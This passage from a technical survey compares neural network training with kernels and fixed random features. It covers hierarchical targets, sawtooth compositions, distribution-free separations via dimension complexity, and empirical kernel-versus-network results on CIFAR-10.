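The figure n_c m^L has a simple explanation. Synonyms have the same parent, so they occur equally often in each class. Other strings usually don't, because the random rules favour some strings in some classes. If there are v symbols at each level, then mv different strings can appear at a given place. There are m^L sequences of choices leading from a class to that place, so each string arises in about m^L/(mv) ways. The random variation in this number, relative to its size, is about

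(m^L/(mv))^(−1/2).

This is the signal. With N examples, about N/(n_c mv) belong to a given class and contain a given string, so the relative sampling noise is about (N/(n_c mv))^(−1/2). The vocabulary size v cancels when we set the signal equal to the noise, which gives N = n_c m^L.

If this explanation is right, removing the correlations between strings and classes should make the task hard for deep networks too. Cagnetta and colleagues constructed a version without these correlations, which includes parity as a special case. Deep convolutional networks performed close to random guessing on it, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. A hierarchical target whose lower levels are uncorrelated with the label can therefore be as hard for a deep network as a parity.

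Most of this evidence consists of experiments and approximate calculations. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, prove that a deep convolutional network trained by gradient descent learns the task from about m^L examples, up to smaller factors. Their procedure trains one layer at a time, starting at the bottom:

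1. A ridge regression predicts the label from the first string of s symbols alone. Its output approximates the probability of each class given that string, which is the same for synonyms.
2. Rahimi and Recht's random cosine features turn groups of these outputs into new feature vectors. Groups that stand for the same string of higher-level symbols get nearly equal vectors, and different strings get nearly orthogonal ones.
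3. The next layer runs the same regression one level up.

Although each stage on its own is a fixed-feature method, the network as a whole is not, because every stage after the first uses features that depend on the labels through earlier stages.

Training one layer at a time works here, although it fails for the quadratic networks that need backward correction. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the signal each layer receives. In the grammar, once we know which string the current layer is reading, any remaining variation in its input is independent of the label, so the layer has no higher-level part of the target to overfit. The proof assumes that the learner knows s and that strings with different parents have noticeably different class probabilities. The paper verifies the second assumption for one family of random rules. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many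 examples is still a conjecture, supported by the experiments.

Two recent papers also study hierarchical targets with Gaussian inputs. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth in Learning High-Dimensional Hierarchical Targets*, show that gradient descent can reduce the effective dimension step by step, turning one high-dimensional problem into a sequence of smaller ones. They also propose targets that should require any chosen number of layers, but Ren and colleagues point out that the guarantee for these targets is partial and conditional. Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, fit a three-layer model with a spectral method at each layer. The intermediate representation reveals structure that isn't accessible from the raw input, though this result is for the spectral method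 rather than ordinary gradient training.

### Compositions that oscillate

In the results so far, kernels fail because the input has many dimensions. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, keep the input one-dimensional and increase the number of compositions instead. Their main example starts from the tent function

τ(z) = 2 max(0, z) − 4 max(0, z − 1/2),

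which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as z goes from 0 to 1. Applying it L times gives a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks. A network with L layers of two units each computes it exactly, but its main frequency is exponential in L.

The tangent kernel is biased towards low frequencies. On a circle, its eigenvalue at frequency k is of order D²/k², where D is the depth of the network that defines the kernel. Making that network deeper multiplies all the eigenvalues by about the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the bias. In a numerical check with depths from 2 to 10, the eigenvalues fell as k to the power −1.98 or −1.99.

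Ganguli and Constantinescu compare the kernel with the best possible method on the class of small networks containing the sawtooth. To guarantee a fixed error across this class, the best method needs between about L³ and L⁴ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. They put the kernel's requirement at 4^L or more. For L = 12, these formulas give at least 16.8 million examples for the kernel and at most 20,736 for the best method.

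The figure of 4^L is probably too high. The proof uses a lower bound for the hardest function with a given kernel norm, but the sawtooth may not be that function. Fitting waves up to frequency 2^(L−1) requires estimating about 2^L coefficients, and ridge regression with a small enough penalty should estimate them from roughly 2^L examples, up to smaller factors. The number of examples needed would still grow exponentially with L, but at L = 12 it would be about 4,096 before constants, and the gap would appear only at larger L.

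The comparison also doesn't involve a trained network. The polynomial bound applies to a method that searches the whole class for the best fit, which gradient descent doesn't do. Ganguli and Constantinescu trained networks of different widths and depths on the sawtooth, and also tried residual connections, other nonlinearities and several optimizers. From about L = 5, none of the networks learned it, and the error always stayed near 1/12, the error of predicting the mean.

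They therefore used sparse parities to compare trained networks with the tangent kernel. With d = 30, k = 4 and 10,000 examples, a two-layer network had an error of 3 × 10⁻⁷, while the kernel did no better than predicting a constant. This confirms that the kernel fails on parities, but it is little evidence about the role of depth, since two layers were enough.

On smooth targets, the kernel matched or beat the network. For low-frequency cosines and 5,000 examples, its error was around 10⁻¹¹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for a wide two-layer network. Ganguli and Constantinescu also prove that there is no exponential gap when the target contains only low frequencies. A composition is a problem for the tangent kernel only if it creates high frequencies.

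### Which of these networks can training find?

The sawtooth comes from older work on depth separation, which shows that small deep networks can approximate some functions that small shallow ones cannot. Gradient descent often fails to learn these functions. Nichani and colleagues cite a result that a deeper network can learn a function by gradient descent only if a three-layer network can approximate it. Extreme cases of depth separation are therefore poor candidates for showing that depth helps training.

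The results in this section differ in what they prove about each side of the comparison.

| Target | Deeper network | Fixed features or fewer layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F(x) + αG(F(x)) | Proof that training reaches an error of about α⁴ | Proof that kernels and fixed lists stay above α²/16 |
| Deep quadratic networks | Proof that training reaches any error | Proof that kernels and fixed lists need d to a power of order 2^L |
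| Polynomials of a degree-k feature | Proof that training succeeds with about dᵏ examples | Proof for kernels only |
| max(0, xᵀAx) | Proof that training reaches an error of about d^(−1/6) | Proof that two-layer networks need enormous width or weights |
| Random hierarchy model | Proof that training succeeds with about m^L examples | Experiments and a conjecture |
| Sawtooth | A small network exists, but training failed in experiments | Argument that the tangent kernel's cost is exponential in L |

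The training procedures in these proofs also differ from common practice. The procedure in the first row uses ordinary stochastic gradient descent on both hidden layers, with a fixed output layer. The algorithm for the deep quadratic networks adds layers in stages while the earlier ones continue to train, and it uses a matrix factorisation to start each new layer. The procedures in the next three rows train one layer at a time.

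## Whether the advantage depends on the input distribution

Almost every gap between networks and fixed features described so far assumes a particular input distribution, such as Gaussian coordinates, uniform bits, or a mixture that reveals the relevant bits. Under the stricter requirement of distribution-free learning, an algorithm learns a class of ±1-valued functions to error ε if, for every input distribution and every target in the class, it mislabels at most a fraction ε of new inputs on average. The same fixed list of features must then work for every distribution as well as every target.

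The counting argument is of little use here when the labels are ±1. It requires a distribution on which the class contains many nearly uncorrelated functions. But statistical query algorithms also fail on such a class, as sparse parities showed, and gradient descent behaves roughly like a statistical query algorithm. Since one bad distribution is enough to disqualify the network, both methods fail, and proving a separation requires a different argument.

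### Dimension complexity and its looser versions

The usual measure of fixed features for classification is dimension complexity. For a class H, dc(H) is the smallest p for which some feature map φ with p features satisfies

h(x) = sign(w·φ(x)) for every h in H and every input x.

The weights w may depend on h, but φ must be the same for every h. The definition doesn't involve an input distribution, because the sign has to be right on every input. If we write the class as a table of +1s and −1s, with a row for each function and a column for each input, dc(H) is the smallest rank of any real matrix with the same signs. Complexity theorists call this the sign-rank.

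The class of conjunctions (such as "bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off") on d bits has dimension complexity at most d + 1, because a weighted sum of the bits can count the failed conditions. But the class of parities on d bits has dimension complexity exponential in d.

It makes more sense to compare the number of features with a learner's running time than with the number of examples it needs. Kamath and colleagues consider the n functions that each return one of the n input bits. About log n examples are enough to identify the right bit, but a fixed list needs a number of features proportional to n, even if some errors are allowed. The number of features is therefore exponential in the number of examples, but this isn't much of an advantage for the learner, because just reading an input takes n steps.

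A learner also doesn't usually need to get every sign right. Kamath and colleagues define a looser version, dc_ε(H), in which the list of features may be random and the best weights may mislabel a share ε of the inputs on average. The same way of drawing the list must still work for every function and every input distribution. They also define a version in which the list may depend on the input distribution but not on the labels, as if the learner had unlimited unlabelled examples.

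The looser versions of dimension complexity can be far smaller than the exact one. Kamath and colleagues describe a class of functions on n bits that needs only about n⁴/ε random features, while representing it exactly takes at least 2^Ω(n^(1/4)) features. The functions are decision lists, which check conjunctions on separate variables in order and return the label of the first that holds. If the features may depend on the input distribution, another class needs only about 1/ε² of them, however large n is, while its exact dimension complexity is exponential in n.

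In *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, Karchmer and Malach (2025) loosen the definition further. Their average version assumes a prior (a probability distribution over the targets) and allows the list to fail on a small share δ of them.

| Measure | Signs | Functions | Features may depend on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | all correct | every one | the class |
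| Approximate | share ε wrong | every one | the class |
| Approximate, known inputs | share ε wrong | every one | the class and the input distribution |
| Average | share ε wrong | all but a share δ | the class and the prior |

### What success on every distribution implies

Karchmer and Malach prove that if mini-batch gradient descent can learn a class of targets on every input distribution, then a small number of random features can approximate most of those targets. Their model of training clips each gradient entry to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a multiple of c, and the batches must be large enough to keep the sampling error below about c. If T such steps on a model with P parameters reach a small squared error for every target and every input distribution, then for any prior over the targets, a number of random features polynomial in TP/c² is enough to approximate most of them.

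The proof treats each rounded gradient entry as a statistical query, so training amounts to TP queries with a tolerance of about c. These queries are enough to learn the class on every distribution, so D, the largest number of functions in the class that are nearly uncorrelated under some distribution, is at most about TP/c². A theorem of Alexander Sherstov from communication complexity gives the converse of the counting argument, that functions in a class with few uncorrelated members tend to predict one another. With a probability of order D⁻⁸, a function drawn from the prior has a correlation of order D⁻⁸ or more with a typical target. The random features are therefore other functions from the same class, up to sign.

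Boosting, a standard method, then combines many weak predictors into a strong one. It needs roughly D¹⁶ useful features, and finding each takes about D⁸ draws, for a total slightly above D²⁴. For D = 100, that is 10⁴⁸ features. The theorem limits how fast the gap can grow, but it doesn't give a practical replacement for a network.

The limit on precision matters because, as Karchmer and Malach point out, if c is below 1/(8b), where b is the batch size, gradient descent on a specially built network can simulate any efficient learning algorithm. It can then learn parities by simulating Gaussian elimination. Karchmer and Malach interpret their theorem mainly as a limit on distribution-free training, since random features are known to be weak.

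### An OR of conjunctions

The theorem leaves the exact version open. *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (Feldman, Kamath and Srebro, 2026) poses two questions about it as an open problem for the Conference on Learning Theory. The first is whether distribution-free learning with statistical queries implies low dimension complexity. The second is whether a linear model can learn anything that gradient descent on a "benign" network learns under every input distribution, where "benign" excludes networks built to simulate other algorithms. In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system for theory research on both questions and obtained only partial results.

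Patel (September 2026) answered no to the first question in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*. The inputs have m³ bits, divided into m known blocks of m² bits each. Each target has one conjunction per block and returns +1 if at least one of them holds.

The lower bound on features comes from a 2010 theorem of Razborov and Sherstov about the function of two inputs, x and y, that is true when every block contains a position where both have a 1. They proved that its table of signs has sign-rank at least 2 to a power of order m. For a fixed y, the negated function is true when, in some block, x is 0 wherever y is 1. This is an OR of conjunctions, one per block, so each row of the negated table is a function in Patel's class. A list of p features that represents the class exactly would give a matrix of rank at most p with the negated table's signs, so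 p must be exponential in m.

To learn the class, Patel looks for a single conjunction that predicts the label slightly better than a coin flip. If one label is sufficiently more common than the other, always predicting that label already does this. Otherwise, at least one of the m conjunctions holds on at least 1/(3m) of the inputs. This conjunction predicts correctly whenever it holds, and whenever the label is −1, because then no conjunction holds. Its accuracy is therefore at least 1/2 + 1/(5m).

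Finding this conjunction is harder than learning conjunctions usually is, because the other blocks also produce positive labels, which look like errors to a learner that considers only this block. The learner needs an agnostic algorithm, which does nearly as well as the best conjunction even when no conjunction fits the labels perfectly. In 2025, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren found a faster one that takes about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries on a block of m² bits, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Boosting then reduces the error to 1%.

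For m = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, this means 2¹⁰⁰ queries versus 2¹⁰⁰⁰ features. Neither number is polynomial in the input length, so Patel lets the targets depend on only about (log n)^(9/2) of the n bits. Polynomially many queries are then enough, but the number of features must still grow faster than any power of n.

### A hidden layer of counters

Patel's algorithm doesn't train a network, but in October 2026 Barzilai's *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* showed that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class. The network takes each bit and its negation as inputs, and each hidden unit receives input from one block. These 2m² inputs are called literals, and exactly m² of them are active, meaning equal to 1, whatever the bits are.

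Training starts with one sign step on the hidden layer, using a batch of B examples. Each weight moves by 1 against the sign of its gradient, or does not change if the gradient is zero. When computing the gradient, the algorithm adds separate Gaussian noise to each unit's offset for each example, which randomly switches units on for some examples and off for others.

If a unit has a positive output weight and its noise leaves it on for only a few examples, all with label +1, the gradient pushes up the weight of every literal active in at least one of those examples. The other weights have zero gradient and stay near zero.

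For example, suppose a block has four bits, the conjunction is "bits 1 and 2 are both on", and the unit responds only to the examples 1101 and 1110. Six literals are active in at least one of these examples: each of the four bits being on, and bits 3 and 4 being off. Their weights rise by 1. The other two literals, "bit 1 is off" and "bit 2 is off", are the two ways to violate the conjunction. On a new input, the weighted sum is therefore 4 minus the number of violations, which gives 4 for 1100, 3 for 0111 and 2 for 0010. If 1101 were the only example, the sum would be the number of positions where the input agrees with 1101, so the irrelevant bits 3 and 4 would affect it too.

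In general, the unit counts how many of an input's active literals belong to Z, the set of literals that were never active in the unit's chosen examples. If all those examples satisfy the conjunction, Z contains every violating literal, but it may also contain irrelevant ones. Barzilai shows that a small set of examples can remove enough of the irrelevant ones. The procedure starts with Z as the full set of literals. As long as some example in the batch satisfies the conjunction but has more than r active literals in Z, the procedure adds it to the chosen examples. Each addition removes at least r + 1 literals from Z, so the process stops after at most 2m²/(r + 1) additions. For m = 1,000 and r = 10,000, that is 199 examples. With a large enough batch, nearly all new inputs that satisfy the conjunction then also have at most r active literals in Z. This argument works for any input distribution.

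The network relies on chance, rather than a search, to find these examples. Each unit has the right noise pattern with a tiny probability, about B^(−m²/r) up to a constant in the exponent, so Barzilai makes the network wide enough for many units to have it.

### Fitting the output layer

The second stage freezes the hidden layer and trains only the output weights, using the logistic loss and a fresh example for each step. This problem is convex, so a standard guarantee applies if good output weights exist, and most of the proof is devoted to showing that they do.

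For each block i, it is enough to find a combination fᵢ of hidden units that is close to 1 when the conjunction holds and close to 0 otherwise, except on rare inputs. Then −1 + 2(f₁ + … + f_m) has the correct sign. Barzilai builds fᵢ as the product of a cutoff and a polynomial. The cutoff is 1 when the count in Z is at most r and 0 above that. Adding and subtracting counters with different offsets produces it. The polynomial equals 1 when there are no violations and is close to 0 when there are between 1 and r. The small random weights from initialization remain after the sign step and supply the random features that make up the polynomial.

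The choice of r balances two terms in the logarithm of the width. Finding units with the right noise contributes about m²/r, and the polynomial, which has degree about √r, contributes about √r. Setting r to about m^(4/3) makes both terms about m^(2/3). The total training time is then at most exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))).

A fixed list of features has no cutoff fitted to the data, so the same kind of polynomial has to handle up to m² violations and needs a degree of about m. Listing all products of up to about m bits gives an exact representation with about 2ᵐ features, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Razborov and Sherstov's bound shows that no other list can do much better. The network can use a lower degree because its counters have already picked out the region near the positive examples.

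### Why the theorems don't conflict

Karchmer and Malach prove that polynomially many random features are enough to approximate most functions, while Patel and Barzilai each prove that no polynomial number of features is enough to represent every function exactly.

Patel's query bound implies that no input distribution makes more than about 2 to the power m^(2/3) functions in the class nearly uncorrelated, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. By Karchmer and Malach's theorem, a random list of features whose length is the 24th power of this number approximates most functions in the same class, on any input distribution. The 24th power only multiplies the exponent by 24. So if we ignore constant factors and logarithms in the exponent, the network's advantage disappears when the fixed features may make a few errors and miss a few targets.

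The comparison in Barzilai's theorem is therefore uneven, because the network may mislabel a share ε of the inputs, while the fixed list of features has to be right on every input for every function. A stricter test would be whether even approximating every function in some such class takes more than polynomially many features. Nobody has shown that it does, and the link that Kamath and colleagues found to an open problem about threshold circuits explains why. For the exact version, Razborov and Sherstov had already proved a bound.

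This also means that the second 2026 question has a narrower answer than its wording suggests. Barzilai shows that dimension complexity is not a general lower bound on the running time of network training, but the theorem doesn't rule out that a linear model on random features could learn the same class to small error.

### How natural the network is, and how large the gap

The block structure is the smaller concern. It builds into the network which bits belong together, which a fully connected network would have to learn. But the lower bound covers all feature maps, including those designed around the blocks, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

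The injected noise is more of a problem, because nothing else in the proof makes a unit respond to only a few positive examples. Theoretical analyses of training often add noise, but here each unit needs its own noise for each example, at a scale of about m² divided by the square root of log B. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent can achieve a similar separation without the injected noise.

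The sign step is fragile too. It depends on some gradients being exactly zero while others are tiny but nonzero, since a useful unit receives a gradient from only a few of the B examples. All of the hidden-layer gradients could round to zero at the precision that Karchmer and Malach's theorem allows, and the layer's weights would then never change. So Barzilai's algorithm falls outside their model of training, even though Patel shows that the class is learnable with noise-tolerant queries. The algorithm is still much closer to ordinary training than a network that simulates Gaussian elimination. Its hyperparameters depend only on m and ε, and its two-stage procedure resembles those in the proofs for single-index targets.

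Barzilai states the size of the gap relative to a running-time budget R. For every large enough R, there is a class that the network learns within the budget but that has dimension complexity at least R raised to a power of order (log R)^(1/3). This lower bound grows faster than any polynomial in R but far more slowly than an exponential.

The advantage also appears only at enormous sizes. The number of hidden units per block is exp(C m^(2/3) log²(m/ε)) for a constant C. Even with C = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is larger than 2ᵐ until m reaches about 330 million, at which point a single input has more than 10²⁵ bits. In the proof, C is at least 960³. The result settles a question of principle, but no experiments suggest that anything similar happens at practical sizes.

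### An earlier distribution-free guarantee

Barzilai lists Allen-Zhu and Li's 2019 paper among the results that assume a specific input distribution. Their lower bound does assume uniform bits, but their guarantee for the residual network holds for any input distribution. A fixed list of features that fails on uniform bits cannot work on every distribution, so in one sense they had a distribution-free separation seven years before Barzilai.

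The difference is that their labels are real numbers, and fixed features miss only the small composite term, α times a product of bits. If we keep only the sign of each label, that term has no effect, because a bit of size 1 always outweighs a term of size α. The d input bits, used as features, then give every label exactly. Their separation therefore doesn't answer the 2026 question, which is about classification. The real-valued labels also let the network avoid the difficulty with uncorrelated targets, because it can learn from the large term which bits to multiply.

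### Choosing the training distribution

The advantage is small when it must hold for every input distribution, so perhaps most of it comes from favourable ones. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*. They keep the test distribution fixed and ask which training distribution makes the target easiest to learn. They argue that a mismatch between training and test inputs, which researchers usually treat as a nuisance, can make a computationally hard problem tractable with standard training. They also argue that much of the recent progress in machine learning has come from finding better training data rather than better algorithms.

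The main example is parity. Suppose the test inputs are 100 uniform ±1 bits and the target is the product of 50 of them. There are about 10²⁹ such parities. The learner trains instead on independent bits that each have mean 0.98. The expected product of a bit and the label is then 0.98⁴⁹, or 0.372, for a relevant bit and 0.98⁵¹, or 0.357, for an irrelevant one. A few hundred thousand examples are more than enough to distinguish the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones. Once the learner has identified the relevant bits, it can compute the parity on any input, including the uniform ones.

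Malach and colleagues had also used biased bits, but they trained and tested on the same mixture. Medvedev and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm learns any parity when the training distribution is suitably shifted, and that gradient descent does too if it trains a standard network one layer at a time. In their experiments, ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network also learned parities of many bits.

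How much the training distribution may depend on the target matters a lot. Medvedev and colleagues show that if there is no limit on this dependence, gradient descent on a specially built network can learn any function that a small circuit can compute, even with noisy labels. They call this a form of "cheating", because the training inputs can encode a description of the target that the network can use without the labels. Whether a standard network could learn all these functions from well-chosen inputs is an open question. Their stricter definitions let the training distribution depend on the class and the test distribution, but not on the target. The biased bits meet this condition.

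The claim about practice is an interpretation, since Medvedev and colleagues don't measure how much of recent progress came from the choice of data. But the theory supports a version of it. The largest separations for sparse Boolean targets relied on inputs that revealed the relevant bits, and they held even when the fixed features were allowed to make errors. The distribution-free separation is much smaller and holds only when the fixed features must get every sign right.

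A favourable training distribution also doesn't help all methods equally. Hsu's lower bound for kernel methods holds for any training inputs chosen without knowledge of the target, including those with biased bits. A kernel method trained on a million such biased inputs still captures at most about 10⁻²³ of the target on uniform test inputs, averaged over the 10²⁹ parities.

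## How large the gap is on real data

The theorems so far concern targets specified in advance. Nobody can write down the function that turns a photograph into its label, so measuring the gap on real data means training both kinds of method and comparing their errors. A common test is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. In 2023, the best fixed kernel misclassified 8.8% of the test images, while a trained network of the same type misclassified 4.0%. Most of the direct comparisons date from 2020 to 2023, so their accuracies don't represent today's best networks, but the comparisons are still useful for working out what the gap consists of.

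### Pairing each network with its own kernel

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of network with the tangent kernels of their infinitely wide versions. One was a fully connected network with three layers. The other two were convolutional networks with eight layers that differed only in the last step, where one flattened the final grid of features into a list and the other averaged each feature over all positions in the image. The base networks trained at a small constant learning rate with no regularization, which keeps wide networks fairly close to the lazy regime. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classified correctly.

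| | Fully connected | Convolutional, flattened | Convolutional, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base network | 46.2 | 60.7 | 80.6 |
| Average of 64 base networks | 58.1 | 71.3 | 85.2 |
| Tangent kernel | 58.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| Tangent kernel, whitened inputs | 59.7 | 69.8 | 83.2 |
| Best fixed kernel, with augmented data | 62.4 | 73.2 | 84.8 |
| Network with augmented data and tuned training | 69.4 | 85.6 | 86.7 |

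Architecture matters more here than whether the features are fixed or learned. Switching from the fully connected kernel to the convolutional kernel with averaging adds almost 19 points without any learned features. The largest difference between a base network and its own kernel is 12 points, and the kernel scores higher.

Much of that 12-point lead comes from randomness rather than better features. A trained network's predictions depend on its random initial weights, while an infinitely wide network's kernel has no such noise. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 fully connected networks with different initial weights, the average matched the kernel. For convolutional networks, the average did clearly better than the tangent kernel.

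The effect of tuning is harder to separate from that of feature learning. For the flattened convolutional network, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised accuracy only from 60.7% to 61.3%. Weight decay with early stopping raised it to 75.9%, nine points above the tangent kernel, even though the kernel's penalty was tuned. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas ridge regression on tangent features penalises their distance from their starting values. Weight decay can therefore push a network out of the lazy regime, so some of the gain that seems to come from better tuning may come from feature learning.

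Some architectural advantages also disappear when the features are fixed. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, which should help the network recognise an object that has moved, but this weight sharing has no effect on the flattened architecture's predictions at infinite width. When Lee and colleagues tested finite networks on shifted images, a wide flattened network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrower network with weight decay lost it much more slowly. The architecture with averaging was the most robust, because averaging makes the output nearly independent of position whether or not the features change.

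Preprocessing also strongly affects the accuracy of fixed kernels. Whitening rescales the inputs so that their principal directions have more similar variances. Carefully limited whitening raised the averaging kernel's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2%, which closed most of the gap to networks trained on whitened inputs. Full whitening made both kernels and networks worse. This fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that kernels rely on unequal variances to pick out the directions that matter.

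How a fixed-feature model is fitted can also distort the comparison. Lee and colleagues linearized a finite averaging network around its initial weights and trained it by gradient descent. After more than ten million steps, it had reached only about 70% accuracy and still hadn't fitted the training set, while the infinitely wide kernel, solved exactly, reached 77%. Pooling worsens the conditioning of the tangent features by a factor of about the number of pixels, which makes gradient descent extremely slow. A low score for a linearized network may therefore reflect slow optimization more than poor features.

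Adding more tangent features doesn't necessarily help either. A kernel that uses only the last hidden layer of an infinitely wide random network usually did slightly better than the full tangent kernel and took about half the computation. The same trend appeared on small tabular regression tasks from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets. Those tests compared only the two kernels, so they don't show whether kernels beat trained networks on tabular data.

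### From 77% to 91%

Later kernels did much better than 77%. In 2020, Shankar and colleagues reached 89.8% with a kernel based on Myrtle, a small convolutional architecture. Lee and colleagues point out that this kernel was partly tuned on the test set, so 89.8% may be slightly too high. They also point out that no finite network corresponds exactly to the kernel.

In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted kernels to a large set of augmented images, which networks usually have and kernels usually lack. They expanded the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with random crops, flips and changes of colour or contrast, and solved the resulting system of a million equations across many machines. A tuned Myrtle kernel reached 91.2%, the highest published accuracy for a kernel method at the time, while a trained Myrtle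 network reached 96.0%. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set for the same classes, the kernel reached 79.4% and the network 89.8%. The kernel made about twice as many errors as the network on both test sets.

Augmentation explains part of the gap, but it's hard to say how much, because the kernel was still improving as the number of augmented copies grew, and networks usually see new variations of each image throughout training. The gap closed when the extra data came from a different source. Adlam and colleagues trained a Myrtle kernel on 1.6 million images from CIFAR-5m, a synthetic data set produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The kernel reached 89.1% on the real CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 89.0% for an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-5m. The architectures differ, so this is a weaker comparison than the one between the two Myrtle methods.

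Fixed kernels were competitive in several other tests:

- On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, the kernel reached 44.7% without augmentation. Two trained networks reached 43.1% and 45.4% under the same restriction.
- In predicting how mutations affect a viral protein used in gene therapy, the kernel beat the best previously reported method on three of six ways of splitting the data and lost on the other three. Its largest win was a rank correlation of 0.64 against 0.48.
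- In predicting the biological activity of about 400,000 small molecules, a graph kernel had an average precision of 0.265. Two ordinary graph networks had 0.202 and 0.227, but the leading method had 0.301.

For the proteins and molecules, Adlam and colleagues chose each kernel from 1,000 trial settings by its error on a small labelled validation set. The features therefore depended partly on the labels, but choosing among 1,000 kernels weakens the counting bound by a factor of at most 1,000.

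Larger comparisons are difficult mainly because these kernels need so much computation and memory. On CIFAR-10, the Myrtle kernel has an error of around 10%, compared with around 40% for a Gaussian kernel, but it takes around 300 GPU hours to compute instead of less than a minute. With five million examples, the table of kernel values fills about 100 terabytes. None of these comparisons involves a language model, and the same method would be impractical for one trained from scratch. If each predicted word counts as an example, a billion examples would need a table of about four million terabytes. Fine-tuning uses far less data, but it starts from learned features, so it doesn't test features fixed in advance.

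### How fast the error falls with more data

The ranking of methods at one training-set size may change with more data. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) therefore measured how quickly each method's test error falls as the training set grows. Their main task was to distinguish dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. They fitted each method's error to a multiple of N^(−β), where N is the number of training examples and a larger β means faster improvement.

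| Method | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained Myrtle network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Tangent kernel at infinite width | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Tangent kernel of the finite network at initialization | 0.185 | about 42 times |

This experiment isolates the effect of feature movement better than comparing the highest accuracies does. All three methods used the same architecture, optimizer and training settings, and they provably become identical as the width grows. The difference in β must therefore come from finite width, which lets the network's features move. The difference also persisted under most changes in tuning. The network's exponent was 0.262 with a learning rate ten times lower and 0.333 with one three times higher, and it stayed near 0.3 without momentum, without early stopping, or with full-batch gradient descent.

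A network becomes a kernel method at infinite width, so if the kernel does worse than the finite network, widening the network must eventually raise its error. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks on 4,000 examples, the error fell at first as the width grew, then began to rise towards the kernel's error. The rise was clearer on a second task, deciding whether a house number's digit is odd or even, where they had enough compute to train networks with up to 4,096 channels. These networks used the scaling that leads to a fixed tangent kernel, so the result doesn't apply to networks under the maximal-update parameterization.

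A difference in exponents makes the gap grow steadily but slowly. With β equal to 0.307 for the network and 0.213 for the kernel, the ratio of the kernel's error to the network's grows by about 24% for every tenfold increase in data, so it nearly doubles between 1,000 and a million examples. On synthetic targets the change can be much larger. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a staircase function with eight terms on 30 bits, and on a polynomial of degree 5 in three hidden directions among 20. In both cases, the network's error fell orders of magnitude below the tangent kernel's after roughly 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its tangent kernel had similar errors up to about 10,000 examples.

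The difference depends on how well the initial kernel suits the target. Kernel regression learns a target quickly if most of it lies along the kernel's leading eigenfunctions, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. Göring and colleagues found that this condition holds much better for CIFAR-10 than for the staircase, and this correctly predicted which kernel would do well. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) found that the alignment between kernel and target also gave a good ranking of how hard a range of tasks were for a deep network to learn. A tangent kernel can therefore help predict which tasks are hard for a network even when it is a poor substitute for the network.

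### Kernels taken partway through training

Computing the tangent kernel at later points in training, rather than only at initialization, shows when the network acquires useful features. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data. They then linearized the network around its current weights and trained only the linear model. After three to four epochs of ordinary training, the linear model's error was at most a third of that of a model linearized at initialization. After 30 to 90 epochs, the linear model matched a network trained normally for 200.

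Each linearized model starts from the predictions the network has already learned, so its accuracy doesn't measure the kernel alone. A network linearized at the end of training would match the original even if its tangent features were useless. Vyas and colleagues removed this advantage by fitting the tangent features without the network's current output. When they trained a network on N examples and refitted its final kernel to the same examples, the kernel was about as accurate as the network. Refitting it to N fresh examples gave similar accuracy, so the learned kernel captures most of what training achieved.

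However, a kernel learned from limited data improves only slowly when it is fitted to more data. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on between 1,000 and about a million examples and fitted each kernel to 500 new examples. The kernels kept improving over the whole range. When they held a kernel learned from 16,000 or 64,000 examples fixed and fitted it to more examples, its learning-curve exponent was only about 0.1, lower than the initial kernel's, although the kernel learned from 64,000 examples was more accurate than the one learned from 16,000. So the features must keep improving with the data for the network to maintain its faster learning curve.

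The two papers seem to disagree about when the improvement happens. Fort and colleagues describe a fast, chaotic phase of two to three epochs followed by slow, steady change. Vyas and colleagues found no such transition when they plotted both error and training time on logarithmic scales. After about half an epoch, the kernel improved at a constant rate on that plot until the network had nearly fitted its training data.

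Both descriptions can fit the same measurements. If the error halves with every tenfold increase in training time, it halves between epochs 1 and 10, then takes until epoch 100 to halve again. This looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one on an ordinary time axis, but it is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Vyas and colleagues say their results are compatible with the earlier experiments and dispute only the interpretation of those experiments as showing a phase transition.

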